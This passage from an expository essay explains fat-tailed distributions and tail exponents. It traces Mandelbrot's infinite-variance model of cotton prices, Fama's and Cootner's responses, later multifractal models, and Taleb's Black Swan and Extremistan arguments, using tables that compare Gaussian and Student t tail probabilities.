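# Black swans and fat tails: Mandelbrot's and Taleb's case that extreme events are underestimated

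## What a fat tail is and how the bell curve understates extremes

A probability distribution has a fat tail if its extreme values become rare much more slowly than they would under the bell curve. Benoit Mandelbrot (1924–2010), the mathematician who founded fractal geometry, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, argued that market prices, insurance losses and wars have fat tails, and that anyone who models them with the bell curve will badly underestimate the largest events. In *A focus on the exceptions that prove the rule*, a 2006 article for the Financial Times, they complained that risk managers concentrate on what is normal and treat extremes as an afterthought, when large deviations should dominate the analysis. In *How the finance gurus get risk all wrong*, a Fortune article on CNN Money, they rejected several standard tools (standard deviation,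 value at risk, the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options) because all of them rest on the bell curve. The Bank of England's *Tails of the unexpected* takes up Taleb's diagnosis that economists went wrong by using the bell curve almost everywhere.

Few people now dispute that the bell curve is a poor guide to crashes. They still disagree about how fat the tails are and whether anyone can measure them. They also disagree about whether markets and ordinary people underestimate the tails, whether insurers can pool such risks, and whether the absence of another world war since 1945 is evidence of anything. Mandelbrot modeled price changes with stable laws, a family of distributions with infinite variance. Taleb argues that the events that matter most, which he calls Black Swans, can't be measured at all. Statisticians who work on extreme value theory reply that they can model the tail separately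 from the rest of the distribution.

### The Gaussian distribution and its tail

The bell curve is also called the Gaussian, or normal, distribution. Its mean and standard deviation determine it completely. The curve peaks at the mean, and the standard deviation measures its spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. About 68 percent of draws from a Gaussian land within one standard deviation of the mean.

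Human height roughly follows a bell curve. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio between the largest and smallest populations of American towns and cities is at least 150,000, which no bell curve with a sensible standard deviation could produce.

For questions of risk, the useful quantity is P(X > x), the probability that a draw X exceeds a level x. For a Gaussian, the chance of landing more than k standard deviations above the mean is close to e^(−k²/2) / (k√(2π)) when k is large. The trouble is that k is squared in the exponent, so the chance shrinks very quickly as k grows. Going from k = 5 to k = 10 takes the exponent from −12.5 to −50.

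Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* ("sigma" means standard deviation), calculated how often a bank would have large daily losses if its profits and losses followed a bell curve. They assumed 250 trading days a year and counted only losses, so the probabilities are one-sided. A loss of at least 2 standard deviations is expected on one day in 44. At 5 standard deviations, the chance is about 3 in 10 million, or one day in about 14,000 years of trading. At 10, it is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, about 38 quadrillion times smaller than at 5.

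### Power laws and the tail exponent

Now take a distribution whose tail follows a power law. For large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−alpha),

where C is a constant and alpha is the tail exponent. The smaller alpha is, the fatter the tail. Doubling the threshold divides the chance by 2^alpha, and it does so wherever in the tail one starts. With an alpha of 3, the divisor is 8.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, illustrates the rule with wealth and an alpha of 2. If one person in 250 has more than 2 million, then one in 1,000 has more than 4 million and one in 4,000 has more than 8 million. Doubling the threshold divides the number of people above it by four, at any level of wealth. Newman proves that power laws are the only distributions in which this ratio is the same at every scale, though he adds that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually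 the law holds only above some minimum value.

A fair comparison with the Gaussian needs a curve with a bell-shaped middle and a power-law tail. The Student t distribution is the usual choice. Its one shape parameter, the degrees of freedom, is also its tail exponent, alpha. The table compares the Gaussian waiting times from Dowd and colleagues with those for a Student t with an alpha of 3, rescaled to have the same standard deviation.

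| Loss of at least | Gaussian: one day in | Student t, alpha of 3: one day in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 days | 49 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 741 days | 144 days |
| 4 standard deviations | 126 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 13,932 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 standard deviations | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years |

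In the top row of the table, losses of 2 standard deviations are slightly rarer under the fat-tailed curve. Total probability must equal 1, so a distribution with more enormous moves and the same standard deviation must have fewer middling ones. Taleb notes that as tails fatten to resemble those of financial markets, the share of days within one standard deviation rises from 68 percent to between 75 and 95 percent. For the Student t in the table, it is 82 percent. A fat-tailed market can therefore look calmer than a Gaussian one on most days, and a risk manager who judges by those days will underestimate the risk of extreme losses.

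The bottom row recalls a remark from August 2007, when David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained a hedge fund's losses by saying that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Commentators said one such move should happen once in 100,000 years, but if losses are Gaussian the wait is about 130 orders of magnitude longer. Dowd and colleagues reject the defence that real losses have fat tails, arguing that shifting the decimal point a hundred places still leaves an event that never happens. They dismiss it too quickly, because with an alpha of 3 the wait shrinks to about 300 years, which makes one such move plausible bad luck. Several in a row would still be unbelievable if each day were independent of the last, but in markets large moves tend to follow large moves, a pattern known as volatility clustering.

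### When the mean and the variance exist

If the tail exponent, alpha, is small enough, the distribution has no finite variance, or even no finite mean. We can see why the mean can be infinite by dividing the tail into bands that each reach twice as high as the one before (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on). Each band has 2^(−alpha) times the share of draws of the band below it, and those draws are twice as large, so it adds 2^(1−alpha) times as much to the mean. If alpha exceeds 1, the contributions shrink and their sum is finite, but if alpha is exactly 1, every band adds the same amount and the sum grows without limit.

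The same calculation works for the variance, except that squares quadruple from band to band, so the variance exists only if alpha exceeds 2. Kurtosis, a common measure of tail fatness, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian. Fourth powers grow sixteenfold from band to band, so the kurtosis exists only if alpha exceeds 4. A quantity with an alpha of 3 therefore has a mean and a variance but no kurtosis.

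Newman explains that every real sample from a distribution with an infinite mean still has a finite average, but these averages differ wildly because a sample occasionally contains an enormous value. The average of the data in hand is therefore no guide to the next batch. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates power-law data with human heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with their real average of 1.7 metres, some 180 million people would stand 17 cm tall, nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and grow surer of their estimate of the average, until a single giant overturned it.

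Similarly, the measured kurtosis of market data can depend mostly on a single observation. In more than half a century of data on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, Taleb found that the largest observation supplied about 80 percent of the sum of fourth powers used to calculate kurtosis. In Gaussian data over the same span, the largest observation would have supplied about 0.8 percent.

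Two theorems explain why statisticians nonetheless trust averages and use the Gaussian. By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean converges to that mean as the number of draws grows, even if the variance is infinite. The central limit theorem also requires a finite variance. Under these conditions, the sum of the draws, once centred and rescaled, approaches a Gaussian, whatever the shape of the original distribution. This gives a reason to use the bell curve in finance, because a year's logarithmic return is the sum of about 250 daily ones.

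Both theorems describe a limit, but in their basic form neither specifies how much data is enough to get close to it. Taleb also points out that when the draws have a power-law tail but a finite variance, the centre of the sum's distribution becomes Gaussian while the remote tails, which risk managers want to know about, do not.

Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy (2025), in *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years*, looked for this drift towards the Gaussian in real returns. They used the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures distance from the Gaussian and gives extra weight to the tails. In their daily data, the statistic fell from 191 for two-day returns to 0.26 for 256-day returns. A test would reject the Gaussian at the usual 5 percent level only above about 0.76. But a data set holds far fewer long intervals than short ones, and with few observations the extremes may not appear.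 Safari and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it seems serious to me.

### Three claims that are often run together

People who say "markets have fat tails" may mean that extremes are more common than under a Gaussian, that the tail follows a power law, or that the tail is so fat that the variance or the mean is infinite. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

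A single observation can come close to proving that tails are fatter than Gaussian. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the loss a 10-sigma event. Taleb considers someone who had been 99.9 percent sure that returns were Gaussian, and whose only alternative was a Student t with a tail exponent (alpha) of 2. The event has a chance of about 1 in 10²³ under the Gaussian and 1 in 203 under the alternative. (A Student t with that exponent has no finite standard deviation, so Taleb matches the scale of the two curves instead.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the returns are Gaussian drops to about 2 in 10¹⁸. The calculation all but rules out the Gaussian, but it gives little support to the power law in particular, because it includes no other alternative.

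Safari and colleagues also found tails clearly fatter than Gaussian in monthly prices going back to 1871, daily and minute-by-minute futures prices, and two cryptocurrencies. Volatility clustering explains part of this, because a mixture of calm and volatile periods produces more extremes than a steady market. After they corrected for clustering with GARCH, a standard model in which today's volatility depends on recent volatility and recent moves, the tails were thinner but still fat.

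Showing that a tail follows a power law is harder. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the chance of exceeding x under a power law is a straight line with slope −alpha, and for a long time researchers treated a straight line on this graph as sufficient evidence. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) warns that other curves also look straight over part of their range. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is Gaussian. Its mean, variance and kurtosis are all finite, and its line eventually bends downwards, but the data may not extend far enough to show the bend. Newman's example is the abundance of North American bird species, which spans more than five orders of magnitude and is probably lognormal.

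The Student t is a different kind of alternative because its far tail is a power law, so the dispute is over where that tail begins. In the table above, going from 5 to 10 standard deviations divides the chance by 7.7, close to the factor of 8 expected from the power law, but going from 2 to 4 divides it by only 6.6. A researcher who fitted a pure power law to the moderate losses would therefore get the exponent wrong.

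Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, proposed a stricter procedure. The researcher estimates the exponent and the minimum value above which the law holds, tests whether the data could plausibly have come from the fitted law, and then compares its likelihood with that of the lognormal and other candidates. They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that had been conjectured to follow power laws. Some failed, and the paper describes those that passed only as consistent with a power law.

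Share prices can have power-law tails without having infinite variance. In *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024) studied 15,605 daily returns on the S&P 500 from 1961 to 2022. They estimated an alpha of 2.69 from the 50 largest losses and 2.85 from the 500 largest. In a widely used summary of market data, quoted in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023), Rama Cont puts alpha above 2 and below 5 for most series. These estimates imply that the variance is finite, but the kurtosis may well be infinite.

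Estimates of alpha go lower outside the stock market. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risk and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. The mean is infinite when alpha is 1 or less. No sample can confirm an infinite mean directly, because the average of a finite sample is always finite. The claim relies on extending a fitted curve beyond the largest loss on record. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) builds its theory on such distributions but states that nobody can be certain that any real data set comes from one.

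Researchers define alpha in two ways, so these numbers can't always be compared directly across papers. Taleb, like Kiriliouk and Zhou, uses alpha for the exponent of the chance of exceeding x. Newman and Clauset use it for the exponent of the density, the height of the probability curve at x, and that exponent is larger by one. Clauset's published figure for the battle deaths of interstate wars is 1.53, which converts to 0.53 in Taleb's notation and implies an infinite mean. Reading 1.53 as Taleb's alpha would wrongly imply a finite mean.

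## Mandelbrot's case: prices with infinite variance

The model Mandelbrot wanted to replace dates from 1900, when the French mathematician Louis Bachelier described the price of a security as a random walk. Bachelier assumed that successive price changes are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a variance proportional to the time over which they are measured. Mathematicians call a process with these properties Brownian motion. Later writers applied the assumptions to the logarithm of the price instead, because a share that costs 100 dollars tends to move about twice as far in a day as one that costs 50.

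Economists had known since at least 1915 that large price changes are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*, Mandelbrot (1963) drew attention to the instability of their sample variance. He squared the daily changes in the logarithm of the cotton price from 1900 onwards and plotted the average of the squares as more days were added. Since the mean change is close to zero, this average is practically the sample variance, which should settle down if the true variance is finite. It was still fluctuating widely after more than a thousand days.

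In a 1962 abstract, which he later printed with his annotated edition of *The variation of certain speculative prices* (1963), Mandelbrot listed four ways in which Bachelier's model fails. Large price changes are more frequent than it predicts, some are practically instantaneous, successive changes seem to form patterns, and the sample variance differs from one period to the next. He argued that a single assumption, infinite variance, could explain all of these except some of the patterns. He thought this was simpler than concluding that the cotton market kept changing its rules, so that no stationary process could describe it.

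The wandering average follows from that assumption. If price changes have a tail exponent (alpha) of 1.7, their squares have a tail exponent of 0.85, which is below 1, so the squares have an infinite mean. Their running average falls slowly during calm periods and jumps whenever a price change sets a new record for size. Its typical size grows with the number of observations N as N^(2/alpha − 1), so ten times as much data typically makes the sample variance about 1.5 times as large.

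Kurtosis is even less stable, as its typical value grows in proportion to the sample size N. Mandelbrot used this to answer Paul Cootner, an MIT economist who believed that well-informed traders keep prices within bounds. Cootner had pointed out that price changes over fourteen weeks have a much smaller kurtosis than changes over one week. But he had some 250 weekly changes and only 18 fourteen-week ones, and under infinite variance the smaller sample should show the smaller kurtosis anyway.

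### Stable laws

In Bachelier's model, daily price changes are Gaussian and independent, so weekly and monthly changes are Gaussian too and differ only in their spread. Mandelbrot wanted to keep this convenient feature, so he looked for other distributions that have the same form after independent draws from them are added.

Suppose that U₁ and U₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, centred on zero. The distribution is stable if, for any positive multipliers a and b, the sum aU₁ + bU₂ has the same distribution as a single draw multiplied by some number c. The three multipliers then obey the rule

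c^alpha = a^alpha + b^alpha.

For the Gaussian, alpha is 2 and variances add. For the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, alpha is 1 and the multipliers themselves add. The French mathematician Paul Lévy worked out the whole family in the 1920s, and only the Gaussian member has a finite variance.

Four numbers specify a stable law. Alpha, which is greater than 0 and at most 2, determines how fat the tails are. Beta runs from −1 to 1 and measures skewness, gamma sets the scale, and delta sets the location, which is the mean if alpha exceeds 1. When alpha is below 2, both tails follow a power law, unless beta is 1 or −1, in which case only one does. The tail exponent is the same alpha that appears in the addition rule. When alpha is 2, the distribution is Gaussian. Mandelbrot proposed that changes in speculative prices have an alpha between 1 and 2, which gives them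 a finite mean but infinite variance.

The addition rule also determines how spread grows with time. A change over T days is the sum of T daily changes. If each has a scale of 1, then c^alpha = T, so the scale of the sum is T^(1/alpha). Because the standard deviation is infinite when alpha is below 2, Mandelbrot measured spread by the range between the level that one-sixth of changes exceed and the level that one-sixth fall below. The 100-day range is 10 times the one-day range if alpha is 2, which is the usual square-root rule, but about 15 times if alpha is 1.7. In the second case, a risk manager who measured the daily range correctly but scaled it by the square root of time would understate the 100-day range by about a third.

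Stable laws are convenient, but a stronger reason to study them is that they are the only possible limits for centred and rescaled sums of independent draws from a single distribution. This result is a generalised version of the central limit theorem, due to Lévy and later mathematicians. The ordinary theorem covers only draws with finite variance. Some sums never approach a limiting distribution as the number of draws, N, grows. If the draws have power-law tails with an alpha below 2, the limit is the stable law with the same alpha, and the sum is rescaled by N^(1/alpha) instead of the square root of N.

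The standard argument for using the Gaussian in finance was that a price change is the sum of many smaller changes, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies. That theorem assumes the smaller changes have finite variance. Mandelbrot could drop this assumption and accept the rest of the argument, which then leads to a stable law with fat tails.

### The cotton test

Mandelbrot began studying cotton prices by accident. In 1961 he visited Harvard to lecture on the distribution of incomes. His host, the economist Hendrik Houthakker, had a diagram of cotton prices on his blackboard that was almost identical to the one Mandelbrot was about to draw. Houthakker had given up trying to model the prices and challenged Mandelbrot to take over.

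The 1963 paper used three series of cotton prices for its test: daily closing prices in New York from 1900 to 1905, a daily index of American prices from 1944 to 1958, and New York prices on the 15th of each month from 1880 to 1940. Mandelbrot separated the rises from the falls in each series and plotted six curves, on logarithmic axes, showing how often the change exceeded each size. If all six came from one symmetric stable law and differed only in scale, they would have the same shape, because a change of scale only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. He drew the theoretical curve for an alpha of 1.7 on the same graph and invited readers to copy it onto a transparency and slide it across until it covered each of the others.

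Mandelbrot reported that the theory fitted closely. The only discrepancy he noted was in the price falls of 1944–58, where the tails appeared even fatter than the theory required. Falls slightly outnumbered rises of the same size, which suggested a small negative beta. He was "frankly astonished" by how well the theory predicted the monthly changes, and said that leaving out the Great Depression would make little difference.

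One strength of this design is that comparing whole curves avoids the need to read alpha off the slope of a log-log plot. That method is unreliable for stable laws, whose curves straighten out only far into the tail. Mandelbrot's calculations showed that when alpha is above roughly 1.5, the slope in a small sample overstates it, and when alpha is close to 2, the apparent slope can exceed 2. Comparing days with months also tests the theory in a way that a single curve can't, since many distributions can fit daily changes but few keep their shape when those changes are added up over a month.

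But Mandelbrot judged the fit by eye, without standard errors for alpha or a formal test against a rival curve. To check that the process was stationary, he split monthly average prices from 1816 to 1940 into shorter periods, most about 15 years long, and found the plots "adequately straight and uniformly spaced", except for 1880–96. He conjectured that only the scale had changed since 1816, apart from the Civil War and times when the government controlled or supported prices. Changes of scale matter, however, because mixing calm and volatile periods fattens the tails by itself.

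He assumed that successive daily changes are independent. He called this the basic assumption of his argument and said the argument would need revision once someone improved on that assumption. He also had to treat a month as infinitely long, because the limit theorem concerns sums of infinitely many draws.

Mandelbrot checked numerically whether daily price changes were independent. If they are, and their tails follow a power law, a huge monthly change comes mostly from one huge daily change. The chance of a huge monthly change should therefore equal the chance of an equally huge daily change times the number of trading days in the month. He first compared the monthly prices with the daily prices from around 1950 and found an "absurdly large" ratio between the two chances, which he attributed to price supports. He then used daily data from around 1900, a period he chose "haphazardly but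 not actually at random", and got a ratio of 18. This was too low, because he believed that cotton traded seven days a week at that time, or about 30 days a month.

The seven-day week was a mistake. Someone had trimmed a footnote from the data sheets, and the supposed Sunday prices were weekly averages. In a 1972 correction, which he reprinted with *The variation of certain speculative prices*, Mandelbrot wrote that removing them improved the fit and eliminated the discrepancy in the number of trading days. He added that the corrected daily curves for 1900–05 almost coincided with those from the 1950s. The last two claims are hard to reconcile, because a series that matched the 1950s data should bring back the absurdly large ratio. The *Journal of Business* had accepted the original paper without review, because it was about to print an issue and its editors in Chicago already knew a report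 on which they could base the decision.

### Outliers and stop-loss orders

Statisticians who found too many large price changes for a Gaussian often traced each one to a cause, such as a war or a crop failure, and removed it before fitting a Gaussian to the rest. Mandelbrot objected that there is often no gap between the outliers and the other observations, so the choice of what to remove is arbitrary. Removing large values also brings any distribution closer to the Gaussian, so a good fit to the remaining data is not evidence that price changes are Gaussian. He did not deny that large changes have causes that observers can identify afterwards, but he held that the same distribution still determines how often such changes occur.

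He accepted ignoring the largest values only when estimating the centre of a distribution whose shape is already known, because they carry little information about the centre. Estimating risk depends on those values.

The other remedy was to assume a mixture of two Gaussians, one of them rare and very wide. Mandelbrot objected that two are not enough to reproduce the erratic behaviour of the sample variance, and that adding more destroys the model's simplicity. This objection is weaker than his argument about outliers, because it shows only that a mixture is less elegant than a stable law, and a less elegant model may still describe the cotton market accurately. The economist Peter Clark later fitted cotton prices with a mixture of Gaussians that has a finite variance.

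The practical conclusion of the 1963 paper concerned stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level. If a price has moved a very long way over two days and daily changes are Gaussian, it most likely moved about half the distance each day. If daily changes follow a stable law with fat tails, it probably moved almost the whole distance on one day. The same reasoning applies to hours and minutes. Bachelier's prices move continuously, so a falling price passes through every level on the way down. Mandelbrot's prices move by jumps, and the expected number of jumps larger than u in any period is proportional to u^(−alpha). If a price falls from 100 to 80 in one jump, the investor has no chance to sell at 90. Even if dealers briefly quote 90, they will fill only a small fraction of the orders waiting there.

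Mandelbrot applied this to a trading rule that Sidney Alexander, another MIT economist, had published in 1961. The rule was to buy once the market had risen 5 percent from a low, hold until it had fallen 5 percent from a high, then sell and bet on a further fall. Using share indexes going back to 1897, Alexander found that rules of this kind made far more money than holding shares. But he had assumed that a trader could always deal at exactly 5 percent above the low or below the high. If prices jump, the trader nearly always buys at a higher price and sells at a lower one than Alexander assumed. When he redid his calculations in 1964 to allow for this, most of the profit vanished.

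This was a success for Mandelbrot, who used his theory to identify the error before anyone had corrected the figures. But it supports only part of the theory. Jumps over the 5 percent mark are enough to ruin Alexander's rule, and prices can jump even if their variance is finite.

### Fama's evidence and Cootner's objection

Mandelbrot's most important early supporter was his student Eugene Fama, later a leading financial economist. Fama's *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis* (1963) explained the theory to economists in the same issue of the *Journal of Business* as Mandelbrot's paper. "Stable Paretian" was Mandelbrot's name for stable laws with fat tails. Fama suggested that price changes might get their fat tails from the news that moves them, if the effects of individual pieces of news follow a power law. He also thought the extra risk might help explain why many people avoid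 speculative markets even when the expected gains are large.

Fama acknowledged that under infinite variance the sample variance is probably meaningless as a measure of risk, and that least-squares regression, the standard tool for fitting a line to data, becomes unreliable because it minimises squared errors. Much of the earlier research on prices might therefore be worthless. He recommended measures that do not involve squares, such as the average absolute deviation from the mean. He thought the biggest weakness of stable laws was that statisticians could hardly work with them. Explicit formulas for their density exist in only a few cases, and without a formula he could not say how far an estimate of alpha was likely to be wrong. In his doctoral thesis he estimated alpha in three ways for each of the thirty shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, hoping to bracket the true value. The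 estimates were consistently below 2.

Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, gave a fuller account of the same thirty shares. He had about 1,100 to 1,700 daily changes for each share, ending in September 1962. For each share, he counted the changes more than 2, 3, 4 and 5 standard deviations from the mean, in either direction. The table gives the totals for all thirty shares. The last column shows the counts expected if the same 39,289 daily changes followed a Student t distribution with an alpha of 3, which has finite variance.

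| Distance from the mean | Expected under the Gaussian | Observed by Fama | Expected under Student t, alpha of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 standard deviations | 1,787 | 2,058 | 1,592 |
| More than 3 standard deviations | 106 | 448 | 544 |
| More than 4 standard deviations | 2.5 | 120 | 242 |
| More than 5 standard deviations | 0.02 | 45 | 127 |

If price changes were Gaussian, a given share would move by more than 5 standard deviations about once in 7,000 years. Fama found such a move every three or four years. He pointed out that his sample was a hard test of Mandelbrot's theory, because he had chosen large, established companies, whose shares are probably steadier than most.

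These counts are strong evidence against the Gaussian, but they do not show that the variance is infinite. The Student t in the last column has a finite variance and would produce nearly three times as many moves of more than 5 standard deviations as Fama observed. Fama offered this part of the study only as a first look at whether the data depart from the Gaussian in the direction Mandelbrot predicted. The case for infinite variance had to come from the estimates of alpha, but a true value slightly above 2 is very hard to tell from one slightly below. Mandelbrot (2001), in *Scaling in financial prices*, acknowledged that Fama's work included some tails with an alpha above 2, which stable laws do not allow. Later estimates for shares are also mostly above 2.

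Cootner reprinted Mandelbrot's paper in his 1964 anthology *The Random Character of Stock Market Prices*, along with his own critique. Cootner wrote that if Mandelbrot was right, almost all the statistical tools economists used were obsolete and nearly all past econometric work was meaningless. He wanted firmer evidence before throwing so much away. Fama likewise said economists should be sure that such a drastic step was necessary.

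This objection is reasonable as an argument about the burden of proof, because Mandelbrot was asking economists to give up most of their methods on the strength of curves he had matched by eye, and he had few replacements to offer. But it is not evidence against his account of cotton prices, since a theory can be true even if accepting it means giving up existing methods. Cootner also questioned the assumption that price changes are independent, which threatened the theory more directly. Mandelbrot conceded that a closer comparison of the daily and monthly data showed that price changes were independent only as a first approximation.

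### Dependence, wild randomness and multifractals

The last section of Mandelbrot's 1963 paper described volatility clustering, which undermined the paper's main model. He noticed that turbulent days come in runs, with rises and falls mixed together, and that calm days do too. He credited Houthakker with stressing this for cotton. He sketched a second model in which the size of today's change depends on the size of yesterday's. Given yesterday's change, today's has a tail exponent of 2·alpha + 1, which is 4.4 if alpha is 1.7. So a price can have infinite variance over the long run even though the distribution of each day's change, given the previous day's, has finite variance and kurtosis.

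In 1965 Mandelbrot proposed a model with long memory, now called fractional Brownian motion, in which the changes are Gaussian but their correlation fades so slowly that the sum of all the correlations is infinite. Unlike the 1963 model, it allows for dependence but has no fat tails. It also doesn't match prices very well. Bouchaud (2026), in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, points out that returns in liquid markets are close to uncorrelated, since traders could otherwise make easy profits. The size of the moves, however, does have a long memory.

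The most damaging evidence against the 1963 model came in 1972, when the economist Robert Officer compared share returns over intervals of different lengths and found that the tails become thinner as the interval lengthens. If daily changes were independent draws from a stable law, monthly changes would have the same alpha. Safari and colleagues found a similar shift towards the Gaussian in much longer records.

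Mandelbrot accepted the finding and agreed that his model would need revising, but he denied that it vindicated Bachelier's Gaussian model. Tails can get thinner without becoming Gaussian, and investors care about changes over days and weeks, which everyone agreed were far from Gaussian. Officer's result shows that price changes cannot both be independent and follow a stable law, and most economists responded by giving up the stable laws, whereas Mandelbrot gave up independence.

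Mandelbrot distinguished three states of randomness, mild, slow and wild, which he compared to solids, liquids and gases. Under mild randomness, extremes are negligible and averaging works as textbooks describe, so spreading money over 100 independent investments cuts the risk to a tenth. Under slow randomness, averaging works eventually, but the fat tails last for a long time first. He put the GARCH models of changing volatility in this class. Under wild randomness, averaging helps much less or not at all. With an alpha of 1.7, for example, the average of 100 independent investments still has about a seventh of the spread of a single one.

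Mandelbrot held that financial prices remain wild even over a century. His evidence was again mostly visual: he showed a chart of the volatility of New York share prices over more than a hundred years and argued that its bursts resemble those in records of a few decades. He also noted that ten days supplied 40 percent of the return on the S&P 500 in the 1980s. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because gains and losses on ordinary days largely cancel out. Even in a Gaussian market, the ten best days would supply a sizeable share of a decade's net gain.

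His final model, developed with Adlai Fisher and Laurent Calvet, combines fat tails with long memory. *A Multifractal Model of Asset Returns* (1997) describes the price as a Brownian motion that runs on "trading time", which speeds up and slows down at random relative to clock time. One can construct trading time by dividing a period into parts, giving each a random share of the total activity, and repeating the process within each part over ever shorter intervals. Some moments receive a large share at every stage, and these become bursts of activity inside longer bursts. When trading time runs fast, the price makes several large moves close together, in either direction, so the same mechanism produces both volatility clustering and fat tails.

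One can test this by raising absolute price changes over a time interval T to some power q, averaging them, and seeing how the average grows with T. In Bachelier's model it grows as T^(q/2), so the exponent rises linearly with q. In a multifractal model the average is still a power of T, but the exponent changes nonlinearly with q. Calvet and Fisher (1999), in *A Multifractal Model of Assets Returns*, reported that these averages, called moments, scale as powers of T for the Deutschmark-dollar exchange rate and several series of share prices.

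The multifractal model dropped the claim that had made the 1963 model famous, that prices have infinite variance. It allows alpha to take any value above 1, so the variance may be finite or infinite. It can therefore fit shares with an alpha near 3, which the 1963 model could not. It is also harder to refute. An alpha reliably above 2 in a market would have ruled out the 1963 model there, whereas almost any estimate is compatible with the multifractal model. Its general form also has, in theory, infinitely many parameters. Mandelbrot replied that each parameter has a clear meaning and that some versions need only a few.

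Bouchaud, a physicist who works on financial markets, regards the stable-law hypothesis as wrong in detail, because very large returns are rarer than it implies. But he thinks its central message, that extremes are far more common than under a Gaussian, still holds. Much of the later work has followed Mandelbrot's ideas about dependence. "Rough volatility" models, which Bouchaud describes as a modern synthesis, again use fractional Brownian motion, but to describe volatility instead of the price itself.

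## Taleb's case: the rare events that matter most cannot be measured

Mandelbrot kept looking for a better curve than the Gaussian. Taleb agrees that the Gaussian is wrong for prices, but he doubts that anyone can know the right curve in the far tail, where it matters most. Statisticians disputed this when they reviewed his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) recommends using power laws to think about extremes, whether or not the data really come from them. Changing one number, the tail exponent (alpha), shows how much a decision depends on rare events. If it depends on them heavily, he would rather change the decision than search for a better estimate of alpha.

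### Black Swans, Mediocristan and Extremistan

People who have seen only white swans do not expect a black one. Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, uses "Black Swan" for an event that lies outside what people normally expect, has an extreme effect, and is explained afterwards as if it had been more predictable than it was. His examples include the First World War, the rise of Hitler and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of these events happen partly because people do not expect them. If American officials had taken the risk of such an attack seriously on 10 September, airliners would have had locks on their cockpit doors and fighter jets would have been on alert, so the attack would probably not have happened.

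In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) sorts random quantities into two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan, no single observation changes the total much. If the heaviest person on the planet joins a sample of 1,000 people, their combined weight barely changes. In Extremistan, one observation can exceed all the others combined, as Bill Gates's wealth would if he joined the sample. Taleb also assigns to Extremistan any quantity whose behaviour he does not understand, so the term covers tails that might be fat as well as tails that the data show to be fat.

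Mandelbrot's point about large two-day price moves also distinguishes Mediocristan from Extremistan. Two people with a combined height of 4.1 metres are most likely each about 2.05 metres tall. Height is roughly Gaussian, and under a Gaussian, two independent draws beyond 3 standard deviations are about 1,800 times as likely as a single draw beyond 6. But if two people have a combined wealth of 36 million dollars, one of them most likely owns nearly all of it.

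### The turkey and the problem of induction

Taleb's best-known example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days. A turkey that kept statistics would grow more certain with each meal that people cared about its welfare, and it would be most certain just before the farmer killed it.

This is the problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferring the future from the past. Statistics offers a partial answer. If every day carries the same independent risk, then 1,000 safe days rule out a daily risk above about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 5 percent level. But this assumes a stationary process, and the turkey's risk is not stationary, because the farmer has already chosen the date of the slaughter. The feeding records contain no trace of that date.

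Taleb says that Black Swans come from incomplete knowledge and that fat tails only make their consequences worse. The turkey's mistake, for example, has nothing to do with fat tails. Taleb's argument therefore has two parts that need separate evidence. The first is that the rules may change without warning, and the second is that nobody can measure the tail well enough even if the rules stay fixed.

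Taleb estimates that it takes about 3,000 days of data to establish the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 days or more if it happens once in 5,000. The rarer the event, the less can be learned from the data and the more the estimate depends on theory.

He blames two habits of thought for hiding this. The narrative fallacy is the habit of fitting a story to past events and mistaking it for understanding. His example is the economist Ben Bernanke, who in 2004, three years before the banking crisis began, gave reasons why economic life had become more stable. The ludic fallacy (from the Latin for "game") is the habit of treating real-life risks like those in a casino. A gambler knows how many numbers are on the roulette wheel, but an investor has to infer the possible outcomes and their odds from past results.

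### When one day decides the statistics

To show how little the results can reveal, Taleb examined daily price changes for the S&P 500 and 42 other share indexes, currencies, interest rates and commodities, with 16 to 56 years of data for each. Kurtosis is calculated from the sum of the fourth powers of these changes, and he worked out how much of that sum came from the single largest day.

| Series | Years of data | Share from the largest day |
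|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 94% |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 79% |
| Crude oil | 26 | 79% |
| Nikkei (Japanese shares) | 23 | 72% |
| Median of the 43 series | – | 12% |
| Gold | 35 | 4% |
| Wheat | 49 | 2% |
| Gaussian benchmark | about 40 | 0.6% |

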